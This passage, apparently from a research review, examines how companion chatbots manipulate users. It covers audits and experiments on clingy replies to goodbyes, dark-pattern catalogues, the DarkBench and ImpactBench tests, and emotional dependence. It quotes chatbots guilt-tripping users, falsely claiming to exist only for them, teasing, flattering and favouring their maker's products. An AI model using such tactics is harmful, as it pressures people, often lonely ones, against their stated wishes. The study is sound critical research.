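It is similarly hard to infer an operator's motive from most product features. An operator may add memory because users ask for it, because it improves retention, or both. The best evidence of motive would be internal documents showing which measure staff were trying to raise and what they did when it conflicted with users' interests.

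Operators reply that people use what they value. Irvine and colleagues similarly assume that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment offers some support. Participants wanted to use GPT-5.2 again more often than the older GPT-4o, and they also rated it as more useful. Someone who talks to a character every evening may simply enjoy it, as other people enjoy a television series.

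Retention figures don't distinguish people who enjoy an app from people who want to stop using it and can't. They also don't show whether heavy use makes people more or less lonely. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. To measure that, an operator would have to ask people weeks later, including those who had already left, whether they were glad they had spent time on the app.

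## Emotional pressure and other manipulative tactics

Goodbyes are a good place to look for manipulation because a user who types "I'm going to head off now" has plainly told the operator what they want. If the chatbot's next message keeps them in the app, it has either changed their mind or made it harder for them to leave.

### Three replies to a goodbye

A single message is persuasion if it still gives the user a reason to do what it asks once anything false and any pressure that isn't a reason are removed, and manipulation if its effect depended on the parts removed.

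"Goodnight" asks for nothing, so it passes.

When a chatbot says "Before you go, I want to tell you something", it makes people stay to find out whether the news matters. A user planning a trip might be glad to hear that the last train leaves at ten, but a chatbot with that information could include it in the same message and let the user decide what to do about it. The model may also make up the "something" only when the user asks for it, in which case the message is a false promise that relies only on curiosity.

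A chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I exist only for you" is manipulating the user with a false claim. The same model is talking to many other people, and nobody has shown that a character suffers when a user logs off. Without the false claim, the message gives the user no reason to stay. People stay because they are reluctant to hurt someone, and an operator can exploit this good trait to lengthen a session.

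Manipulation is harder to judge in role-play. Someone who has chosen to talk to a jealous vampire may enjoy its pleas to stay as part of the story without believing them. But a user who says they have to leave for work is making a real decision, and a reply in character can still pressure them to change it. The vampire could instead say it is sorry to see them go, without trying to keep them there.

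### Does manipulation require intent?

People usually call someone manipulative only if that person means to influence others, but perhaps nobody intended a chatbot's replies to do so. A model trained on novels and conversations has processed thousands of reluctant goodbyes and can produce one without being instructed to. If the operator also selects for replies that keep users writing, as Chai did, the software will favour clinging replies whenever they have that effect.

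A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices against their own interests or intentions. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) judge designs by their effect on users, whether or not anyone planned them. They accept that a chatbot's dark patterns can come from the model's statistics, but point out that platforms differ in which patterns they show, so the operator's design choices still matter.

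A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can still exclude a sad film that keeps someone up late, because the film makes no false claim to a viewer who is trying to leave. This addresses the objection that such a definition covers too much. Training can also take the place of intent. If an operator keeps whatever replies prolong conversations, the chatbot may continue to use a clinging line because it is effective, even if no employee has ever read it. The case for calling the line manipulative is weaker when the model has merely copied it from fiction, although the user is under the same pressure.

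Whether a message is manipulative depends on how it works on the user, but whether the operator is to blame depends on what it knew and could have changed. An operator that has never reviewed what its chatbot says when users leave may be careless, but one that has seen manipulative messages and keeps them because they lengthen sessions is using them deliberately.

### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The main evidence on goodbyes comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors. They first found that, in real conversations on three apps, nearly a quarter of users announced they were leaving, and were more likely to do so after a longer conversation.

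The researchers then tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A simulated user exchanged four messages with a chatbot, then sent a natural goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that the chatbot's memory would not affect the results. Two people independently sorted the replies, with almost perfect agreement, and found six tactics.

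| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16 |
| Restraining the user, in words or role-play | "No, you're not going" | 13 |
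| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Joshi and colleagues write that 21% of responses accused the user of emotional neglect, but that is 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps that used any of the tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, used none.

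Accounts of the study give different overall figures. An August 2025 draft gave 43%, while Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported more than 37% a month later. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), the announcement of a talk by De Freitas, gives "over one-third". The later version of the paper gives 37.4%, the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Without Chai as well, the average is 43.4%, which may explain the draft's figure. Across all 1,200 goodbyes on the six apps, the rate is 31%.

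On the five apps, a person who always says goodnight would get a manipulative reply every two or three evenings, if real conversations resemble the simulated ones. Real conversations may differ, because the simulated ones lasted only four exchanges and a chatbot with months of shared history might be more or less manipulative. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been possessive because their creators wanted drama. The audit was complete by May 2025, and the apps may have changed since.

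Flourish shows that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and still let users leave. The reason for its result is unclear, because a wellness app differs from a role-play app in its characters, users and business aims. The rates also don't closely match the operators' known efforts to increase engagement. Chai, which had published its experiments on keeping users talking, had the lowest rate of the five.

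### What people do when a chatbot clings

De Freitas and his co-authors ran three experiments to test whether the tactics work. They report a total of 3,300 American adults, although the final samples add up to 3,458. The last two samples were nationally representative.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a ready-made goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. The researchers did not test replies that ignored the goodbye. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. They received extra pay for the additional time but didn't know about it in advance, so they had no financial reason to stay.

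The third experiment measured the possible harm to the operator. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they were to stop using it. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
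| One more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The widely reported figure of 14 times comes from the reply that hinted at one more thing. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The increase is more than 14 times the original number, which means people sent nearly 16 times as many messages. The multiple is so large partly because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic gained the chatbot three or four very short messages and 82 seconds. That is a small loss for one person on one evening, but an operator with millions of users would notice the total.

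Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived, and the researchers tested which feelings could account for the extra use. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained part of the extra writing after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that participants protested in short bursts. Enjoyment explained none of the extra use. This is the study's best evidence that the replies were manipulative, since people who stayed because they were having fun would have stayed for their own reasons. The evidence is indirect because participants gave all the ratings after the conversation had ended.

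Guilt had no measurable role either, but the experiment was a poor test of it because few people feel they owe much to a chatbot they started using 15 minutes ago. According to the Harvard Gazette, an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their AI companion. Those users might respond very differently to a chatbot's message that says "I need you".

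The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, and even these replies added to the app's message count. Many users were polite, even after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm. One offered to come back after eight that evening, and another reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Others were less polite, and one replied, "weirdo..."

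The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hint works only when the user has a relationship with the chatbot. The hint had the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. But five to fifteen minutes is a narrow range, and the experiment did not test appeals to guilt or obligation, where a long attachment would probably matter most.

These experiments probably overstate how often the tactics would keep people chatting in ordinary use. Participants had to say goodbye and wait for the reply, but most real users leave without saying goodbye. Those who do say it can close the app before the reply appears. The experiments also measured only one goodbye per person, so they cannot show whether someone who gets the same plea every night starts to ignore it, gives in more often or deletes the app.

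### A penalty for clumsy manipulation

In the third experiment, physical restraint and claims of hurt raised people's intention to quit by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. People who read these replies were also more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressing for an answer raised the intention to quit by about 15 points.

People rated the hint about one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did not make them more inclined to quit, complain or blame the company. It also kept people longer than any other tactic. Commercial pressure may therefore lead operators that track both engagement and complaints to drop the cruder begging and keep the hint.

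The penalty for a real app could be much smaller than these ratings suggest, because participants only read about the invented app and said what they would do. People often stay with services they complain about, and someone attached to a character has more to lose by leaving than a stranger reading a screenshot.

### A catalogue of 37 patterns

A chatbot can also act against its user's interests at moments other than goodbyes. Joshi and colleagues collected the dark patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They ended up with 37 patterns in five areas.

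| Area | What the patterns do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Draw out or keep more information than the user intended | Meta AI, asked to keep a secret, promised: "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul" |
| Misleading information | Misstate what the chatbot is or can do | Replika described its product as "a companion that truly cares" |
| Engagement | Prolong use beyond what the user wanted | ChatGPT ended an answer with a teaser about what it could reveal next |
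| Emotional connection | Simulate feelings, need or distress | A companion app called Cute AI begged a user not to "leave cruelly" |
| Money | Press or trick users into paying | Replika sent a blurred "romantic selfie" that the user could not open, and the chatbot then mentioned the paid version |

Some manipulative patterns are in the app's interface rather than the chatbot's messages. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but the version that Joshi and colleagues examined made it easier to continue than to stop. The button to keep chatting was large and black, while the option to end the conversation was a line of small text that read "This was helpful", which doesn't clearly tell users what it does.

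The patterns can also reinforce one another. A user who believes that a character cares about them may tell it more, stay longer and hesitate less before buying a subscription. Joshi and colleagues consider some features, such as streaks or a cute avatar, acceptable in some settings but harmful in combination. They want operators to avoid other features altogether, including appeals to guilt and hidden purchases.

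The catalogue lists possible tactics with examples, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that any company deliberately targets users at vulnerable moments, for instance by showing them advertisements when their self-esteem is low. They also hadn't seen a chatbot make people pay to avoid losing something they already had, though an operator could easily do this by threatening to delete a character's memories unless the user upgrades. Someone with two years of conversations in the app would find it hard not to pay.

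The catalogue also covers behaviour that isn't manipulative. In one example, a chatbot asked for room dimensions after a question about furniture. In another, ChatGPT offered to interpret a user's lab results and warned the user to leave out names and ID numbers. Both requests have an obvious purpose that the user can assess, so they pass the test for persuasion, even if the operator gains data. The catalogue also includes false statements that a model makes by accident. These can do serious damage, but an operator would deal with them differently from a chatbot's plea for the user not to leave.

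### DarkBench and ImpactBench

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such behaviour across models in *DarkBench*. They wrote prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and had language models write more in the same style, for a total of 660. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models. Three of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged all the answers, including their own. This may have introduced some bias. In the test of whether a chatbot favoured its own maker's products, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less deceptive than the other two judges did.

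On average, the judges found the dark pattern in question in 48% of answers. The rate was 79% for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, and 13% for sycophancy. The category closest to the companion apps' goodbyes is "user retention", where a chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. That rate averaged 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

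The prompts were meant to provoke manipulation, so these figures do not mean that half of ordinary conversations contain it. One category, harmful output, isn't manipulation if the user has asked for the material, although leaving it out changes the average by only about one percentage point. The researchers tested the models without the system prompts that operators add, so an app built on one of these models might behave better or much worse. They also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but their test can show only that a model favours those products, not that anyone designed it to.

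All 14 models that DarkBench tested date from 2024 or earlier, so it is now mainly useful as a historical record and a test method. Its results still show that high rates of false friendship were not inevitable with the technology, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed far less of it than Llama 3 70B on the same prompts. More recent tests of single patterns, such as the sycophancy scores from August 2026, also found wide gaps between models.

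*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses simulated users who talk to each model over many turns, because a single answer can't show how pressure builds over a conversation. Each simulated user has a personality and a hidden goal that may draw out bad behaviour. At set points, it also has to pursue a particular aim, so that different models face similar situations. The instructions and the model that plays the user stay the same for every chatbot tested.

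The test of this method covered 48 scenarios and three models. The fixed points made conversations more consistent. With the hidden hostile goal, the share of failures detected rose from 35.9% to 39.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages come from a small subset used to check the method, so they don't measure how current models behave in general. Because the users were simulated, the test also can't show whether a real person would have stayed in the conversation or felt worse afterwards.

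### Noticing a tactic and resisting it

Protecting people would be simpler if they could resist manipulation once they had learned to spot it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Watchdog* with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers planted dark patterns in both conversations, including flattery, a bias towards certain brands and claims of human experience.

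One group had no help. The other four had an animated dog on the screen, linked to a separate model that monitored the conversation. Two of these groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and the other two received a warning whenever the model detected a tactic. In each pair, one group also had to write a response before continuing.

Across all groups, 80% of participants did not flag any manipulative messages. Participants who received no help followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. Simple warnings at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. With warnings that also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, not reliably different from either of the other two. Neither form of advance training produced a significant reduction.

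The simple warnings changed people's choices without making them flag more messages or report greater awareness afterwards. Participants may have seen no need to flag something the dog had already pointed out, though that wouldn't explain why their reported awareness stayed the same. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 71.7% also doesn't measure how well manipulation works, because every group faced the planted tactics and some people would have accepted the same recommendations from an honest chatbot.

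The results for individual tactics are similar. Participants flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot posed as human, more than for any other tactic, yet still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of those recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people recognized that a shopping assistant was steering them but still often chose the promoted product. Labels and a warning also hardly reduced the chatbot's influence in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

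Noticing manipulation might not be enough to protect people from it. A shopper can see that an assistant favours one product and still have no better information about the others. Someone who knows that a character has no feelings may still find it unpleasant to be rude to it. Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns often exploit habits such as returning a favour or responding to warmth, and these habits don't disappear when a person understands what is happening.

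Still, recognizing manipulation has some value. According to the HBS AI Institute, people in the farewell study who perceived a manipulative intent were less likely to stay because of curiosity, which was behind the tactic that held people longest. But that tactic, the teaser, looks ordinary, and people have to suspect it just when they want to know what comes next.

Recognizing manipulation helps people less when it makes them angry enough to reply. One participant who told the chatbot "You can't stop me" clearly saw what it was doing, but still sent it another message. An operator that counts only messages and minutes would record that reply as engagement.

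## How emotional dependence forms and how it is measured

People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they need it for comfort so much that they are distressed without it or keep using it despite harm. The farewell experiments gave people only 15 minutes with a chatbot, which is too short for dependence to form. Psychologists have proposed several steps that could lead to it over weeks or months, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

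### From good manners to preference

People apply social habits to machines without deciding to. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University popularized this idea in the 1990s. In one experiment from Nass's group, people who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* that such habits explain why people treat a machine socially, but not why some grow intimate with it.

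In the second step, users attribute human qualities to the machine. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three reasons why people do this. People know human behaviour best, so they use it as a model for everything else. They want to predict what the thing will do. They may also lack human company, which would make lonely people especially susceptible. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) cites Epley's later work to link loneliness to dependence on technology. The experiments in that work concerned gadgets, pets and gods, so they support this step only indirectly for chatbots.

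A user can take this step without holding any false belief. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had an emotional relationship with a chatbot, 35 of whom described it as romantic. Twenty-one spoke of the AI as having its own consciousness, but 14 acknowledged that it was a program running on data. The researchers call this "emotional realism", meaning that the relationship feels real because the user's own feelings are real. Telling such users that they are talking to software tells them nothing new.

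Self-disclosure, or telling someone private things about oneself, builds closeness between friends partly because both sides do it, but a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford, in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being. The association was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. *Social Junk Food* concludes that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend, but a correlation can't establish that. The same pattern could appear because unhappy people with nobody else to talk to confide more in chatbots.

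Users who confide in a chatbot may feel understood. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often rate a chatbot's emotional replies as more supportive than a human's and are surprised by their quality. In one of the experiments it cites, the effect shrank when people knew that an AI had written the replies.

The most direct test of the last step, coming to prefer the chatbot, is a trial that OpenAI helped to run. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned them personal, open-ended or non-personal topics, and asked at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI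 rose by 9.5%. The changes in the non-personal group were negligible.

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the contrast is good evidence that personal conversation changed people's stated preferences, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on them. A changed preference is also far from dependence, since someone who finds a chatbot good at talking through a quarrel has a sensible reason to use it again.

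### Starting with an email

Shi and colleagues argue that these steps more often begin by accident than with a lonely person downloading a companion app. For example, a worker asks a general assistant for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who prompted it. The assistant replies with sympathy, the worker says more, and next time the worker may open the app for the sympathy. They compare this to friendships at work, which also grow out of shared tasks. They call the second part of the process path dependence, meaning that each good experience makes the person more likely to turn to the assistant again and less likely to return to human support.

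Emotional use of general assistants is common. Shi and colleagues cite a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Pew's figures imply a similar share, about one user in five, since 49% of adults use chatbots and 10% of all adults use them for emotional support. People may also not notice that they are doing it. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research in which 92.9% of participants behaved in companionship-like ways in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. However, "companionship-like" is a broad label, and someone who thanks a chatbot warmly may be right to say they don't use it for companionship.

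The evidence that emotional dependence begins by accident, during a practical task, is weaker. It comes largely from an analysis of posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Its members did become attached, so their stories can't show how many others complained to a chatbot about a colleague while getting help with an email and thought no more about it. The 28-day trial didn't test this either, because the researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT every day. The open-ended group came closest to ordinary use, and its members did move towards AI, but not through a task.

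### Where use becomes dependence

Studies often define these conditions in overlapping terms. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, quotes a definition of addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty in stopping. It helps to distinguish between five things.

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Frequent use | How often or how long someone talks to a chatbot |
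| Reliance | Turning to a chatbot for comfort or to manage feelings |
| Attachment | A bond with a particular chatbot that a similar one could not easily replace |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot to the point of distress without it, or of continued use despite harm |
| Addiction | Loss of control over use, with repeated failure to cut back and serious harm |

Suppose a nurse talks to a chatbot character for an hour on the way home from every night shift. This is frequent use if the nurse is following an enjoyable story, but reliance if the nurse uses the conversation to become calm enough to sleep. The operator's log would look much the same in both cases, and the nurse might not be sure which it was.

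One way to distinguish reliance from attachment is to see whether the user accepts a replacement. Someone who uses a chatbot to get through panic attacks may be upset when an update changes it. If a rival chatbot works equally well, that person relied on a service. If no substitute will do, they were attached to that particular chatbot. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a research framework that measures how hard it is for users to adapt to such a loss. But the rival has no record of the user's earlier attacks, so it may be less helpful, and the user could be right not to switch.

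A widow says goodnight to a chatbot character every evening, sees her friends as often as before, and grieves for two weeks when the app closes. Her grief shows attachment but doesn't establish dependence, since people also grieve for dogs they didn't need in order to cope. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, look for use that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy, and hers is none of these. It would look more like dependence if she had stopped telling her friends anything important.

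Dependence is hardest to distinguish from addiction in people who do not want to stop. A housebound man who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day and panics during outages is dependent, but he has never tried to cut down, so nobody knows whether he could. A clinician would want to find out how much the habit harms him. If it does him little harm, treating it as a disorder could take away his main comfort without replacing it.

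### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence and related factors with questionnaires, in which people rate how much they agree with statements. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes one study that used separate questionnaires for human-like qualities, emotional attachment and problematic use. The table includes two of these topics, a statement used by Milton and colleagues, and a question from Chen and colleagues' interviews.

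| Statement or question | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "I think AI is alive" | Belief in human-like qualities | People who know it is software and are attached anyway |
| Trying and failing to cut back | Loss of control | Dependent people who have never tried |
| "I use AI chatbots to manage my feelings" | Reliance | Whether the person has other ways to cope |
| How would you feel if the AI forgot you? | Attachment | The difference between an imagined loss and a real one |

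Chen and colleagues turned their interviews into a 20-item questionnaire and tested it on 673 Chinese users. It has four parts: emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. The researchers intended it as a neutral measure of a bond, so a high score isn't a sign of illness. Romance may have its own part because of who was interviewed. The 52 interviewees had an average age of 23, 45 of them were women, and two-thirds described a romantic partnership. The questionnaire might only partly capture a strong bond between an older man and the general assistant he confides in.

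The AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people, has 15 items that measure emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of human contact) and moral regard for the AI. Separating the first two is useful because a person could feel close to a chatbot without using it to replace human contact.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that many questionnaires meant to measure dependence adapt older scales for addiction to the internet, smartphones or social media. These questionnaires can fail to distinguish emotional from practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost during an outage because a deadline is near could give some of the same answers as someone who misses a companion. Other questionnaires measure strong attachment but include no signs of dependence.

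Milton and colleagues asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent, and 74 agreed. Yet these 74 did not score as dependent on the existing scales. Participants in both groups described dependence as constant use, wanting to save effort, and handing over tasks they could have done themselves. On a five-point scale, the typical member of the dependent group gave only a 2 to the statement about managing feelings, compared with 1 for everyone else. Most of the 74 apparently meant that they could no longer imagine doing their work without a chatbot. The mismatch could mean that the scales miss a real problem or that people use the word "dependent" loosely, but the survey doesn't show which.

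### Attachment, addiction or neither

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes an addiction to chatbots. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether researchers should speak of "ChatGPT addiction", and Milton and colleagues cite it on the danger of treating ordinary behaviour as a disease. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that examined 12 studies. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. It describes a wide spectrum of involvement instead.

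"True attachment" requires more than affection. In attachment theory, which began with infants and their carers, an attached person stays close to the other person, turns to them as a safe haven when upset, explores the world more confidently because they are there, and suffers when separated from them.

A second review gives reason to take the sceptics seriously. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, collected 51 publications on dependence and related subjects, of which only 22 reported new empirical results. Yan rated the evidence as moderate in six of these and weaker in the other 16. Most measured people only once, so they can't show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Yan selected and rated the studies alone and did not keep full search records, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution.

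The main argument for applying attachment theory to chatbots is that they may engage the same psychology as people do, and in some ways more strongly. Harvard's D3, a research institute, calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirm the user and carry little risk of rejection. It cites a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general assistant rated it below their human relationships. But attachment theory requires more than closeness, and a rating can't show what would happen after a separation.

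The best evidence on addiction comes from people's own accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts by Reddit users who described addictive use. According to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the team compared 334 posts with six components of addiction, including withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Because people wrote these posts unprompted, the results don't depend on a questionnaire that assumes an addiction exists. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar research that found withdrawal and relapse alongside lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used language models to help sort another collection of Reddit posts, of which 153 were mainly about relapse, recovery and support.

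These accounts are strong evidence that some people lose control of their use and suffer for it, but they don't establish a distinct addiction. Most of the writers had already decided they had a problem, nobody examined them, and some may have had depression or another condition that explained both the distress and the hours online. Shen and colleagues also found three types of use, which they call escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and epistemic rabbit holes. The last is a compulsive pursuit of answers and need not involve a bond with the chatbot. Someone absorbed in a fantasy story may have more in common with a compulsive gamer than with a person who can't leave an AI partner, so a single diagnosis might fit neither chatbot user well.

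### How many people

The largest published estimate of attachment to a chatbot comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, so 0.15% was at least 1.2 million people. OpenAI reported a billion weekly users in 2026. The same rate would give 1.5 million people, but OpenAI has changed its models since the estimate, which may have changed the rate.

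The estimate comes from software that classifies conversations, and because this kind of attachment is so rare, a small classification error changes the estimate a lot. Suppose exactly 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are attached in the way OpenAI means. The operator can set the classifier's threshold high to flag only the clearest cases, or low to miss fewer. The error rates below are invented.

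| Threshold | Attached users it catches | Others it flags by mistake | Apparent rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 750 (50%) | about 200 (0.02%) | 0.10 |
| Middle | 1,200 (80%) | about 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.22 |
| Low | 1,425 (95%) | about 10,000 (1%) | 1.14 |

The number of attached people is the same in every row, yet the estimate for 800 million users would range from about 760,000 to 9 million. With the low threshold, almost nine out of ten flagged users would be flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. It did not give the classifier's error rates or say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

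OpenAI's figure depends on the definition as much as on the software. OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. By the distinctions above, that is closer to dependence than to attachment, so the widow would not count. Someone who is deeply attached but never reveals it in a message would not count either. The figure also covers a single week, so the number of people who show such signs at some point in a year is probably larger.

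Nguyen and colleagues found a very different rate, with at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of conversations. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.ai and Replika, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. The sample was limited to companion app users who agreed to share their chats, and a single such behaviour anywhere in a long history was enough for a conversation to count. Only 9.8% of the users' individual messages contained one. Visible harm, such as damage to the user's relationships or state of mind, appeared in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%). Most conversations with a warning sign therefore showed no visible harm, although transcripts may not record all the harm that occurs.

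### When the companion changes

Several operators have changed or withdrawn a chatbot while people were attached to it. This let researchers observe separation distress directly, whereas in a survey they can only ask people to imagine the loss. Such a change affects all users at about the same time, whatever their mood that week.

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika. Characters that had been users' romantic partners for months began to refuse their advances. In March, after an outcry, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of farewells, and his colleagues examined users' reactions on Reddit, ran related experiments, and found that many users felt their companion had become somebody else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new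 one. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) also reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes.

The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because users lost a sexual feature and a familiar character at the same time. Some had paid for the feature and were angry to lose it, as customers are when any product gets worse. The link with a changed identity suggests that more than this was involved, but people who were furious about the feature may also have been more likely to call the character a stranger.

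Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, in which users described the closure as the loss of a relationship and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Users can feel a similar loss when a chatbot forgets them. Of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed, 33 described distress when the AI was unavailable or forgot them, and 25 spoke of losing their shared history as something like bereavement.

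GPT-4o was a general assistant, which makes the reaction to its withdrawal more surprising. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back for paying customers within days after protests, and removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Many users said they missed its warmth. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have intended some of the change that users experienced as a loss.

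*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out. At least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement, while OpenAI had put emotional use of ChatGPT at 1.9%. The researchers argue that counting how often people use a chatbot for emotional reasons hides how much it matters to them. That is a fair point, but the 30.5% is a share of complaints rather than of use, and people who have lost something they loved are far more likely to complain than people who noticed no difference. The study also counts users who only sought psychological support as dependent, which is reliance rather than dependence. Its data end before GPT-4o's second withdrawal, when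 users had months of experience with the replacement and had seen that a protest could bring the old model back.

These reactions are the best available evidence against the reviewers who doubt that people become truly attached, since they show real distress at an actual separation. They don't show how many users were dependent. To find that out, researchers would have to follow a whole group of users through a change, including those who never post, and check some months later who had replaced the chatbot, who had turned to other people and who was still struggling.

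## What trials and long-term studies find

Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with chatbots to loneliness, anxiety and depression. Chatbots may cause these problems, or people who already have them may turn to chatbots. Using chatbots less would help if they cause loneliness, but it could take away a comfort if they only attract lonely people.

### Two explanations for one correlation

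In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 160 use a companion app. Half of the users are lonely, compared with 120 of the 840 non-users, or 14%. A researcher who surveys the town once would find that users are more than three times as likely as non-users to be lonely.

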